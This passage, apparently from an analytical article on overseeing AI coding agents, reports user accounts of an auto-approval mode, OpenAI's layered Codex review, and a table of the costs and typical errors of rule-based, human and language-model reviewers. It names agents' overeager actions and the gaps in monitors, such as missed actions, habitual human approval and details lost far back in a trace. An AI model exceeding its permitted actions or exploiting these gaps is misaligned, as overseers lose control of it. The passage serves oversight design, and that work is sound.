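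The rest is mostly impressions. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, described an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Chad Kunsman of Gusto said that the denials made sense. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health said that employees were relieved that they didn't have to monitor their agents for hours. These accounts are good evidence that people like the product but weak evidence that it is safe, particularly since a vendor chose whom to quote.

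These users make exceptions, reserving their own attention for actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, with fixed rules. Zhou manually checks any review the agent writes of a colleague's code. Kunsman verifies every call that touches production infrastructure, and Magnussen doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

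*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, with another layer behind the sandbox and Auto-review. When security software reports something unusual on a machine, an AI agent reads Codex's logs, including the original request and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team. The most expensive reviewers therefore get only a few cases, with more context than the original alert contained. OpenAI gives no figures on how many problems this process finds or misses.

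### Costs and errors by unit

| Unit and reviewer | Main cost | Delay | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System call, kernel rules | processor time, and someone's work to write the rules | microseconds per call | misses a route that the rules don't cover, or blocks harmless work because a rule is too broad |
| Tool call, fixed rules | work to write and maintain the rules | about 2 ms | misses commands that no rule describes |
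| Tool call, language model | tokens for part of the record at each check | about 1 to 2 seconds | reads the user's consent too broadly; auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions at launch |
| Tool call, person | attention, many times per job | until the person answers | approves from habit; testers approved 86% of dangerous commands |
| Plan, person | minutes of reading before work starts | until the person approves | can't catch a danger that appears only in a later command |
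| Trajectory, language model | tokens for a record that keeps growing | none if the monitor runs alongside the agent, but a false alarm can pause the session | raises the alarm too early, or overlooks a detail far back in the record |
| Run, language model | joined records from every agent, and the most text to read | none if the review comes afterwards, when the damage may be permanent | blames the wrong step; BLADE found 31% of natural mistakes in Magentic-One |
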